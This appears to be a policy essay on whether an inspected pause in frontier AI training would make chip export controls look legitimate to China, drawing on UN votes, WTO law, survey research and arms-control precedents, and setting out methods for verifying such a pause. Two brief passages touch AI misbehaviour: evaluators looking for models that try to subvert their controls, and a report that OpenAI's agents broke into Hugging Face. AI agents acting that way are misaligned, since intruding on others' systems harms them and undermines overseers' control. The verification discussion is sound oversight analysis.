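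The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Its early co-sponsors included Pakistan, Russia and Cuba, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). China put forward a new version in 2022, which won 94 votes, and another in 2024, which won 105, from more than half of the UN's members.

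All three texts reaffirm a right to benefit from international cooperation in science and technology for peaceful purposes, and express concern that export controls unduly restrict it. According to SIPRI, the 2022 text noted that undue restrictions "persist", while the 2024 text said they were "increasing" and referred to unilateral coercive measures that violate international law. China softened its wording on the clubs. In 2022 it wanted them "open to participation by all states", but by 2024 it asked only that they be transparent and inclusive within their mandates. That change may have helped China win votes. Brazil, which had just chaired two of the clubs, moved from abstaining to voting in favour.

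SIPRI reports that many governments see the resolutions as an attempt to discredit the widening controls that the United States and its allies have placed on China, including those on advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Nam, in *United Nations General Assembly*, explained New Zealand's "no" vote by saying that the country supports cooperation for development but not initiatives that would weaken efforts against proliferation. Every member of the Australia Group has voted against the resolutions or abstained. India abstained all three times, while Kazakhstan, which follows the group's rules but has no vote in it, supported all three.

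The votes reflect other countries' views on chips only indirectly. SIPRI finds that the resolutions drew on a wider set of grievances, many of them about Western sanctions and national export controls rather than the clubs. It also finds that supply restrictions are one of many obstacles to technology transfer, and that sanctions often matter more. A government could vote with China because its bank transfers kept failing, without having any view on chip controls. Governments also risk little by voting for a resolution in New York. China still belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, and SIPRI sees few signs that the campaign has disrupted the clubs' work.

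The resolutions are more useful as a guide to what China says would make export controls legitimate. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) states the aims as a stronger role for the United Nations and protection for every state's right to the peaceful use of technology. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 also treats nonproliferation and peaceful uses as a single subject. These demands concern access and who makes the rules. Nothing in SIPRI's account of the texts suggests that suppliers' controls would be more acceptable if the suppliers gave up the technology themselves. The criticism covers both the Australia Group, whose members have all renounced chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, some of whose members have nuclear weapons.

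A coalition pause would therefore leave China's stated objections largely unanswered. Beijing could acknowledge that American laboratories had stopped training and still make the same case against chip denial. China's leaders may privately believe something different from their public doctrine, and the officials who draft UN resolutions would probably not be the ones assessing the coalition's motives. But to see the policy as less hostile, the leaders would have to depart from a position that their diplomats have spent years persuading other countries to support.

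### When the forbidden thing is worth more

Neither chemical weapons nor CFCs offered a military advantage close to what governments now expect from AI. Chemical weapons had killed many people, but they were of limited use against a well-equipped army, and a country with nuclear weapons could do without them. States that gave up either one did not have to worry that a rival that kept it would dominate the world.

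By the logic of costly signals, a training pause would be better evidence of motive than anything the Australia Group's members did, because a state seeking dominance could give up nerve gas without giving up much of what it wanted. A rival may therefore give a pause more credit than the long-running complaint against the group suggests.

Higher stakes also make denial more painful. A country that can't get a licence for a chemical reactor can often find another supplier or build its own, and it will not fear for its survival in the meantime. India could wait more than thirty years to join the Australia Group because little that it cared about depended on joining sooner. Its example would do little to reassure an excluded power that believed AI would decide the military balance.

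## What makes economic denial look legitimate to its target

The members of the Australia Group gave up chemical weapons, yet Iran still objected that a group it did not belong to decided what it could buy. Iran's complaint was about legitimacy, the belief that those who impose a restriction have a right to do so. A government may resent the effects of a restriction it considers legitimate, but it has less reason to oppose the restriction on principle.

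A measure's legitimacy can come from the body that authorised it, the conduct of the states that impose it, or the purpose they give for it. If the denying states paused their own AI training, their conduct would change and their stated fear of AI might become more believable, but they would not gain new authority to deny chips.

The excluded power's public and third states also judge whether the denial is legitimate, alongside its leaders. The public can push those leaders to retaliate or compromise, and third states can help enforce the denial or let chips through. A pause might impress only one of these audiences.

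### Who may authorise a denial

China publicly holds that economic coercion needs United Nations approval. Its delegate said in a June 2025 debate that sanctions without Security Council authorisation put one country's domestic law above international law, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. On 1 October 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, speaking for 28 countries, called on "a few Western countries" to lift all such measures unconditionally, Xinhua reported in *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026).

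No measure against China could pass this test without its consent, because China has a veto in the Security Council. If Beijing applied the test strictly, a coalition could not make chip denial legitimate by pausing its own AI training, admitting inspectors or recruiting more members. China would be most likely to consent as part of an agreement it had joined.

Beijing has asked for less in other settings. After the Netherlands and Japan announced limits like Washington's in early 2023, Chinese representatives at the World Trade Organization (WTO) wanted the three countries to notify the WTO of their agreement, Taipei Times (2023) reported. They also wanted the WTO to supervise the restrictions more closely. A coalition could meet the demand for notification by publishing its terms.

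In its formal complaint to the WTO, China also accepts some export controls. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes how China contrasted the about 2,800 items on the American control list with the about 1,800 covered by multilateral agreements and UN resolutions. China objects there that Washington went well beyond what other countries had agreed to.

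The American delegate defended autonomous sanctions, which a state imposes on its own authority, as an effective tool against terrorism and the spread of weapons. Canada's delegate accused several of the resolution's supporters of double standards because they impose autonomous sanctions too. China could face a similar charge over its restrictions on rare earths.

### What the UN votes measure

The General Assembly often condemns economic measures of this kind, and the size of the majority can seem to show how illegitimate the world finds them.

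| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| International day against unilateral coercive measures, June 2025 | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| Unilateral economic measures against developing countries, late 2025 | 127 | 14 | 38 |
| End of the American embargo on Cuba, 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| End of the American embargo on Cuba, 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| End of the American embargo on Cuba, 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

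Far fewer countries voted no in the second vote than in the first, probably more because the wording differed than because governments had changed their minds about sanctions. Many governments evidently preferred to abstain on the later text, whose result appears in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. Altogether, 57 countries voted no or abstained in June, and 52 did so later in the year. Britain had called the June text deliberately divisive, and Japan complained that it created extra annual meetings.

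The Cuba votes are more useful because the sender (the state imposing the sanctions) and the target are the same every year. Support for the resolution fell by 57 votes in two years, although the United States had gained no new authority for the embargo and had accepted no limit on itself. The pressure on Cuba had also grown. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied the island with oil, which effectively cut off its fuel.

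AP's *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* attributes much of the 2026 shift to an American lobbying campaign. Politics in Latin America also contributed. Bloomberg's *US Wins Over 23 More Countries in UN Vote Against Cuba Embargo* reports that Trump's allies govern Colombia, Ecuador and Costa Rica, which all voted against the resolution.

Chip denial depends on the Netherlands for ASML's machines and on South Korea for high-bandwidth memory, and both were among the countries that moved to abstention. Washington can apparently sway such governments without restraining itself, which weakens the argument that it needs a pause to keep supplier countries cooperating. But abstaining on a non-binding resolution requires little of a government, while enforcing chip controls costs its companies sales every year. A government that abstained as a favour might want better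 reasons before accepting that loss.

Countries outside the supply chain may want to be consulted. In the June 2025 debate, Malaysia's delegate, speaking for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, objected that states often impose coercive measures without consulting anyone through multilateral channels, which he called an "exclusionary approach". Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia, so a coalition would want governments there to help restrict that access. Consulting those governments about the rules would answer Malaysia's complaint more directly than pausing the coalition's own AI training.

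### When denial is hypocritical

In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2008) asks why a state far more powerful than all others so often fails to get its way. She answers that world politics has a social structure as well as a material one. A dominant state gets more willing cooperation if others think it uses its power rightfully. To persuade them, it appeals to general rules, which they can then use to judge its own conduct. It is often tempted to exempt itself from those rules, but if it does so too freely, it loses the acceptance it sought.

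Governments can live with a good deal of hypocrisy as long as nobody can prove it. *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013) presents an essay by Farrell and Finnemore about the American secrets leaked by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. They argued that the leaks did less harm by revealing new information than by confirming, with documents, what Washington was doing, much of which clashed with what it said in public.

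Inspectors monitoring a coalition pause would also produce reports, and a series of clean ones would give friendly governments something to cite when they defended chip denial at home. But if inspectors found a secret training run in a defence ministry's data centre, the discovery would damage the coalition more than the same run would have if the coalition had never promised to stop.

Whether chip denial is hypocritical depends on how the coalition justifies it. If Washington says that China's armed forces must not have advanced AI, American training doesn't contradict that, however unwelcome it is in Beijing. Nor does it contradict a stated aim of staying ahead, which is selfish but candid. Continued training at home becomes hypocritical if the coalition justifies denial by saying that frontier AI is too dangerous for anyone to build.

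So a pause supports only the justification based on danger, which covers less than the present controls do. The coalition could not use it to justify barring a Chinese hospital from buying chips to read scans, unless it showed that the hospital might divert them to frontier training. Diversion is a real risk, but coalition members would own the same hardware and rely on inspections to prevent its misuse. Beijing's obvious reply would be to ask for chips under the same inspections.

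China's case against American controls already relies partly on their declared purpose. In its WTO complaint, China alleges that Washington restricts civilian goods "to preserve its technology edge", and quotes an American statute about maintaining leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. A pause would be evidence against the broadest version of this charge. But the statute would remain in force, and the many statements by American officials about staying ahead would still be on the record.

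### How people in target countries respond

Researchers have run several experiments on how publics react to economic pressure from another state. They mostly find that the pressure makes people resent that state or oppose what it wants, but the reaction also depends on the reasons for the pressure.

Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, studied how Israelis responded to the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods produced in the West Bank. Though mild, the measure increased hostility towards Europe and support for hardline policies. In a survey experiment, the researchers also varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents became likely to support concessions only when they imagined a comprehensive boycott by a traditional ally. If this holds elsewhere, the relationship between sender and target matters a great deal,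 and a pause in AI training can't make the United States a traditional ally of China.

Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, examined how American threats affected Chinese views on exchange-rate policy. They considered, among other possibilities, whether threats change what people see as their interests or awaken their national identity. Their evidence suggests that coercion can reduce support for the policy change the sender wants. Chip denial, however, doesn't always come with a demand. When it doesn't, Chinese citizens have no concession to reject, so any backlash would have to appear as anger at the sender or support for retaliation.

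Such anger may spread beyond the country that caused it. Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, used three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021 to test an argument about "generalized reciprocity". They expected American protectionism to reduce Chinese support for free trade in general, as well as for trade with the United States. If they are right, other coalition members could not assume that Chinese resentment would be limited to Washington. Reciprocity might also help the coalition, since people who retaliate against unfairness might also reward restraint, but the experiments concerned trade barriers and did not test this.

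*Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* reports two surveys in Russia that bear most directly on how the stated purpose of denial affects its target. Respondents who read about sanctions thought worse of the country imposing them but did not rally behind their own government, and some groups withdrew support from it. Respondents reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, Russia's annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves, so a coalition has reason to care how it explains chip denial. But the annexation was popular in Russia, and citing it to justify sanctions may only remind people of something they are proud of. If Chinese people see advanced AI as a national achievement, telling them that it is too dangerous to build could have the same effect.

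A coalition that announced a pause and then restarted early might also lose more trust than the pause had gained it. *How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US–China trade cooperation* reports that stories of broken trade promises made respondents trust the other country less, whichever country it was. The study concerns trade commitments, but it is the one in this group most relevant to whether a sender keeps its own rules.

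None of these experiments compared a state that obeyed the rule it was enforcing with one that exempted itself, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a coalition that also bound itself would provoke less anger. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same chip restrictions to everyone in a Chinese sample, telling a random half that the countries imposing them had also halted their own frontier training under inspection, and comparing how hostile the two groups thought the policy was.

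Even a clear result would not show how Chinese leaders would react. The leaders would usually form their view of the pause first, and much of the public would hear that view along with the news. Most people in China would learn of the pause through media that the government controls or censors, and officials could present it as a concession or a trick, or barely mention it. Public opinion might still limit what the leaders could do later, especially if they had spent years encouraging anger over chips.

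### A trade rule that requires restraint at home

One rule of international trade law makes the legality of some export restrictions depend on what a country restricts at home. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, prohibits most bans and quotas on exports. Article XX(g) allows an exception for measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the country takes them "in conjunction with restrictions on domestic production or consumption".

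Suppose a country mines 100 tonnes of a metal a year and exports 40. If it caps exports at 20 tonnes and lets its own factories buy the rest, foreign buyers get half as much from it, but it still mines 100 tonnes. The cap favors domestic factories and conserves no metal, although the country calls it a conservation measure. To use the conservation exception, the country must also restrain its own mining or consumption.

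China lost two cases over this rule. In the Raw Materials dispute, which ended in 2012, the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged its limits on exports of several industrial minerals. China defended its quota on high-grade bauxite as conservation, but the WTO panel found that it had not shown matching restrictions at home. On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body corrected part of the panel's reading of Article XX(g), but the ruling against the quota stood.

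In the Rare Earths dispute China had a better argument, because it also limited mining and production. The judges still ruled against it in 2014, finding that the export quotas served Chinese industry more than conservation. The Appellate Body explained that a country need not burden foreigners and its own people equally, but its restrictions at home must be real and must work together with its export limits.

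Jaffe names the complainants in that case as the United States, the European Union and Japan. The world's leading makers of chipmaking machines come from the same three places. The complainants in effect argued that China could not protect a resource by rationing it to foreigners while keeping Chinese factories well supplied. A Chinese diplomat could make much the same argument against a coalition that called frontier AI too dangerous but kept training it.

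An inspected coalition pause would partly answer a rival's objection to chip denial, because the members would be restraining at home the activity they cited as their reason for restricting exports. This would loosely resemble the even-handedness that GATT Article XX(g) demands. China's mining limits and export quotas applied to the same metals, while the coalition would withhold chips from the rival altogether and restrict only one of its members' own uses of them, AI training.

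The resemblance also has no direct legal effect. Chips are manufactured goods, not an exhaustible natural resource, so the United States could not rely on the conservation exception even if every American AI lab stopped training.

### Why Washington relies on the security exception

The United States relies instead on Article XXI, which allows a country to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances such as the supply of armed forces or an emergency in international relations. Article XXI does not require restraint at home, so a government can invoke it while doing what it is trying to stop another country from doing.

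China began its case against the chip controls in December 2022, arguing, among other things, that the United States breaks Article XI by restricting exports and Article I by treating exports to China worse than the same exports to other members. It also objects that American rules compel other countries to join in. The United States replied that national security issues are political and that WTO judges can't review or resolve them. The American ambassador repeated this even in a short letter agreeing to let Taiwan join the talks, which cites Article XXI in its only footnote (Pagán 2023).

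The American position is almost as old as the GATT. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required export licences for some destinations, particularly in Eastern Europe, but not others. Cuba, then on good terms with Washington, argued that the security exception overrode the duty of equal treatment. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 and never decided whether the licences would have been lawful without the exception.

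Later governments have mostly avoided the question too. South Korea challenged Japanese export controls in 2019 but withdrew the case in 2023 before a ruling. Jaffe thinks the legality of the American chip controls is a surprisingly close call. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee 2026) goes further, arguing that commercial or dual-use chips and AI models do not qualify for the security exception. Much would depend on how closely a panel thought it could examine a state's security claim. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review a state's use of Article XXI, but the United States has never accepted that view.

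China has expanded its complaint several times, most recently in January 2025, but Jaffe wrote in 2026 that no panel had taken up the case. The US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending.

Winning the chip case at the WTO might not help China much. The Appellate Body has no working judges because the United States has blocked appointments for more than six years, and did so for the hundredth time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to this empty body. The United States did this early in 2026 after China won a case about American tax credits, as EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026)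 describes. China may therefore value the chip case mainly as a public statement that the controls are illegitimate.

A coalition pause would leave China's main legal claims intact. The Article I claim is about how China is treated compared with other buyers, such as Japan or Germany, so a pause in training at American laboratories wouldn't affect it. The Article XI claim is about the export restriction itself, which would continue.

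A pause could still help Washington slightly if a panel ever considered its defence. The 2019 panel expected states to use the security exception in good faith, and China calls the chip controls a disguised restriction on trade. An inspected halt that cost American companies money would be useful evidence that the government was not simply protecting them. The panel would still have to decide whether ordinary commercial chips fall within the exception, and a halt to training would be irrelevant to that question.

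## Whether the excluded power could verify the pause

Inspections inside a coalition reassure its members, but they can reassure the excluded power only if it receives the findings and believes them.

In the more favourable of the earlier calculations, a pause raised Beijing's belief that the coalition sought safety from 20 percent to 67 percent. But a dominance-seeker could also announce a pause and keep training in secret. If half the dominance-seekers unwilling to pause did this, and Beijing expected to hear of 90 percent of secret training, a pause with no reported breach would raise its belief from 20 percent to 58 percent. The figure would be 33 percent if Beijing expected to hear of 30 percent of secret training, and 27 percent if it expected to hear of none. Because the coalition's inspectors would report to its members, Beijing's chance of hearing about a breach could be close to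 zero even if the inspectors were excellent.

### What inspectors would have to show

Inspectors would have to establish where the members' AI chips are, what those chips are running, and that no large undeclared sites exist. If the pause covered research, they would also have to establish that research had stopped. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's chips and training runs. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a halt in research. Both papers come from researchers at MIRI and are mainly about governments that have signed an agreement and let inspectors in, whereas an excluded China would not have signed one.

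The table summarises how ready the main methods are, going by the two papers.

| What inspectors must show | Method | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Counting them on site and installing cameras | Yes, given access |
| Where the chips are | Chips that report their own location | No, they need better protection against tampering |
| What the chips are running | Limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data | Nearly, with minor changes to existing technology |
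| What the chips are running | Repeating a sample of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust | No, somebody must first build such a data centre |
| What the chips are running | Power readings | No, they are hard to interpret if a state is trying to mislead |
| What the chips are running | Tamper-proof processors attached to the chips | No, but one version might take under two years |
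| No large undeclared sites | Tracking chips from the factory | Partly, but the work must start early |
| No large undeclared sites | Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, with long precedent |
| No large undeclared sites | Short-notice inspections anywhere | The chemical weapons treaty allows them, but no state has used the right |
| Restricted research has stopped | Auditors stationed in companies | Yes, with a precedent in nuclear power |
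| Restricted research has stopped | AI systems that screen code | Partly, since similar tools already look for bugs |

It is much harder to show what chips are doing than to count them, because companies use the same hardware to train models and to run them. One approach is to log every chip's work and verify enough of the log that the unverified remainder is too small for a large training run. This is demanding for a coalition with many chips. Suppose its members own a million H200s and inspectors can account for 97 percent of them. The other 30,000, if linked by a fast network, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

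Limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data avoids some of this work. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with other groups, which is enough to answer users but not to train a large model across groups. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code.

Scher and Thiergart would look for undeclared sites mostly by tracking chips from the few factories that make them, rather than by searching for secret buildings. This makes sense for the coalition's members, but China would have a serious objection because TSMC, Nvidia and the governments that regulate them hold the production and sales records. China would have to rely on the coalition's own records to check whether the coalition was being honest.

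Research leaves less evidence. Scientists can test many new ideas on so little hardware that Scher knows of no method that would reliably detect all such research. They must still test promising ideas at larger scale, which takes more chips and is easier to detect. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative.

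A coalition pause that stopped only training runs would spare inspectors this problem, but the members could keep improving their algorithms. At the rate quoted earlier, after a one-year pause they could do with one chip what had taken three. Beijing would want to know about that progress even if it were sure the training runs had stopped.

### Who would do the inspecting

A national regulator could start verifying a pause soonest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similarly stationing auditors in AI companies. These auditors could see a great deal, but they would work for the government whose promise Beijing doubts, and outsiders would learn only what the regulator published. If that government ordered a secret training run at a military site, the auditors might not know about it, and they could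 hardly tell China if they did.

Private evaluators working inside companies are less tied to the state and have reputations to protect. But they need the companies' consent for access, and no company can admit them to a defence ministry's data centre.

Scher thinks warrants and inspections would probably need to be international, to avoid lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities. Beijing's trust in an international body would depend on who staffed it. MIRI's draft agreement has American and Chinese inspectors work together. Without China, the same body would consist of the United States and countries that had agreed to deny China chips. Beijing would find the body more convincing if it employed people from states that trade heavily with both sides, or if it belonged to the United Nations, since China, as a UN member, would then receive its reports.

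Inspectors from the excluded power would be the most convincing, because Beijing would not have to rely on anyone else's account, though they could vouch only for the places they were allowed to visit. They would also be the hardest to admit, because a coalition that let Chinese officials into its data centres would probably ask to see China's in return. China might refuse to open them to countries that would not sell it chips.

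### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders began working inside American AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He called this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to give evaluators the same access.

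Anthropic was the first to give this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, and METR can object to the redactions in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

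OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators a month later: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the detailed terms let OpenAI select the employees whom Apollo's evaluators can speak to and withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the scheme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that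 the company had not done what Altman pledged.

These evaluators mostly study how models behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. None of the team's four questions is about how much OpenAI trains. There is also no pause to verify, since Amodei proposes only a slowdown and calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

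The same people would be useful if the companies did pause. METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Evaluators with that kind of access would have a good chance of noticing that a frontier run had started. But the companies choose who evaluates them, and these agreements cover only the companies that signed them. Beijing would see only the redacted reports and could not judge what was missing.

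The volume of evidence may also overwhelm evaluators. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Inspectors checking a pause across several countries would probably also have to rely on AI agents, and Beijing would then have to trust those agents as well as the inspectors.

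### Openness and security

The access most likely to convince a rival may also reveal the most to it. An inspector who reads training code to confirm that it is harmless can learn how a company builds its models. One who only counts chips still learns how much computing power a country has and where to attack it. Inspection works only if it gives enough access to expose cheating without revealing more than the inspected side will tolerate. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so two governments may be unable to agree on a verified halt even when both would prefer one.

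Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that companies restrict access even for evaluators they have chosen. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company withholds its model architecture because it fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other firms. Chinese inspectors would surely see less, because a coalition that denied China chips to hold back its AI would not want them to read code that could help China get more out of the chips it has.

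Some of the methods in the table would reveal less. A tamper-proof processor could confirm that a chip was doing its declared work without disclosing what the work was, and an AI system could read a company's code and report only violations. But the processor would probably come from a company in the coalition, and so might the AI system. The two sides could design and test such tools together, but that would take years and require cooperation that denial makes harder.

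The members could avoid much of the problem by switching off their largest clusters. An inspector would then only have to confirm that the machines were idle, which requires no access to code. This would be expensive because companies use those clusters to serve customers with existing models. A pause that allowed that work to continue would be cheaper for the members but much harder for China to check.

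### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, although no treaty required it to. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years and kept only research on defences, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. This is an uncomfortable precedent for a coalition pause, because a leading power stopped and its main rival did the opposite. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and secretly violated it after it came into force in 1975. Britain's first draft of the treaty included on-site inspection, but the American and Soviet negotiators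 took it out.

The United States was fairly open about disposing of its biological weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) notes that American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four through former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had all been required to attend KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing biological weapons. One version of the claim was that Washington had moved the work to companies and universities, which a tour of an old army building could not disprove.

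The FBI and the US Army had encouraged the suspicion. They had fed false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that a secret weapons programme continued. Leitenberg says that the White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and that the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme because it did not believe the United States had ended its own. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that, at a minimum, Soviet officials appear to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so. Zilinskas calls distrust of Nixon's decision an important factor. Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry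 thought biological weapons were unnecessary, and the American exit may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas infers that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, answered them by claiming that Washington had lied.

The evidence against this is stronger when it comes to the top leaders. After interviewing former Soviet officials and weapons scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the false messages did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. Zilinskas has little doubt that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so it had never depended on an American example. Petrovsky toured the old laboratories after Moscow had decided to expand its programme, so a more thorough visit would have come too late to affect that decision.

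The promoters of the expansion had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering and apparently saw that weapons were the quickest way to get it. The General Staff thought the United States was militarily stronger and worried about a war with China. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly told colleagues in 1971 that better relations with the West would buy time until the Soviet Union could gain the upper hand. Genetic engineering, a powerful new technique, and a treaty without inspectors gave all of them an opportunity.

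Disbelief therefore looks more like an argument that the programme's promoters used than the reason the leaders agreed. This judgement is tentative because the Soviet documents from the period remain classified, and Leitenberg's conclusion is about the effect of the false messages, which were only one source of suspicion. Opportunity explains more, though not because Moscow simply rushed into a field it saw the Americans leave. Ovchinnikov's case probably rested on the fear that the United States would turn genetic engineering into weapons, and that fear was easier to spread among people who thought the Americans had never stopped.

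Inspections can ease honest doubts, but they are less effective against officials who benefit from doubt. The head of a Chinese laboratory who wanted a bigger budget, for example, would have an incentive to insist that American training had moved to a military site. Reliable inspections would at least give his sceptical colleagues evidence to answer him with, which the Soviet sceptics lacked. The coalition's intelligence services would also have to avoid hinting at secret AI projects, even if the bluff seemed useful.

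### What Beijing could find out for itself

China could check the pause itself, without depending on anyone's inspectors. Frontier training needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, and much of this is visible from outside. Satellites can observe data centres, and Scher adds that intelligence services can look for hiring, rented chips and revealing publications. Arms control treaties from the 1970s to New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side to use its own intelligence for verification and forbade the other to interfere. A coalition could likewise promise not to interfere with China's monitoring, without letting anyone in or handing over any code. Beijing would also be more likely to believe its own intelligence services than a foreign nonprofit.

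Power use shows that a site is computing but not what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify training from power readings if a well-resourced state wanted to hide it, and satellite images would be less precise. This is another reason to switch large clusters off, because a site that draws almost no power is not training a frontier model.

The longer companies went without releasing new models, the stronger Beijing's evidence would be that they had paused training. Companies make money by releasing models, so a year in which none of them released anything better would be hard to explain if they were all still training. The first few months would be weak evidence, because companies often hold back finished models. Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI, for example, will study some models that the public can't use yet. A government project might never release anything,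 so even a long period without releases would be weak evidence that it had paused.

The Soviet experience is discouraging here too. Leitenberg says that Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where a secret biological weapons programme could have been operating between 1971 and 1992, yet this did not persuade Moscow to close its own programme. But a frontier training run is harder to hide, because it needs tens of thousands of chips, while work on biological weapons can fit in a few rooms. If Chinese intelligence looked hard for such a run and found nothing, Beijing would have better grounds than Moscow had for believing that the other side had stopped.

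## Whether the pause would be merely tactical

Even if the coalition stops its training and Beijing knows it, a Chinese official could still call the pause tactical, arguing that the members stopped because it suited them and will start again when it no longer does. Inspectors can confirm that a training run has stopped but not why, so they can't settle this.

A self-interested pause isn't necessarily tactical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that act only in their own interest. In one scenario, the leading country pauses while its rival keeps racing, because the leader thinks the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The leader's motive is fear of the technology, and the coalition would want Beijing to believe that the coalition paused for the same reason.

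Nuclear powers and their critics have argued over this kind of restraint since 1946. They have objected to when a state chose to stop, what weapons it kept, what work it could still do, and how easily it could start again.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had finished its most extensive series of tests only days before, while the Americans were about to begin one. Time reported that Moscow said it would be "free to act" if the Americans went ahead. President Eisenhower replied in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that it seemed "peculiar" to finish tests of "unprecedented intensity" and then promise in bold headlines not to test again, while putting the exception "in small type".

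Washington had just considered the same move. The Press' *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958) describes a White House meeting about declaring an American halt to testing before Moscow announced one. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the United States could not adopt such a plan merely for propaganda. Because American officials had considered a halt for that purpose, they were quick to see the same purpose in the Soviet one.

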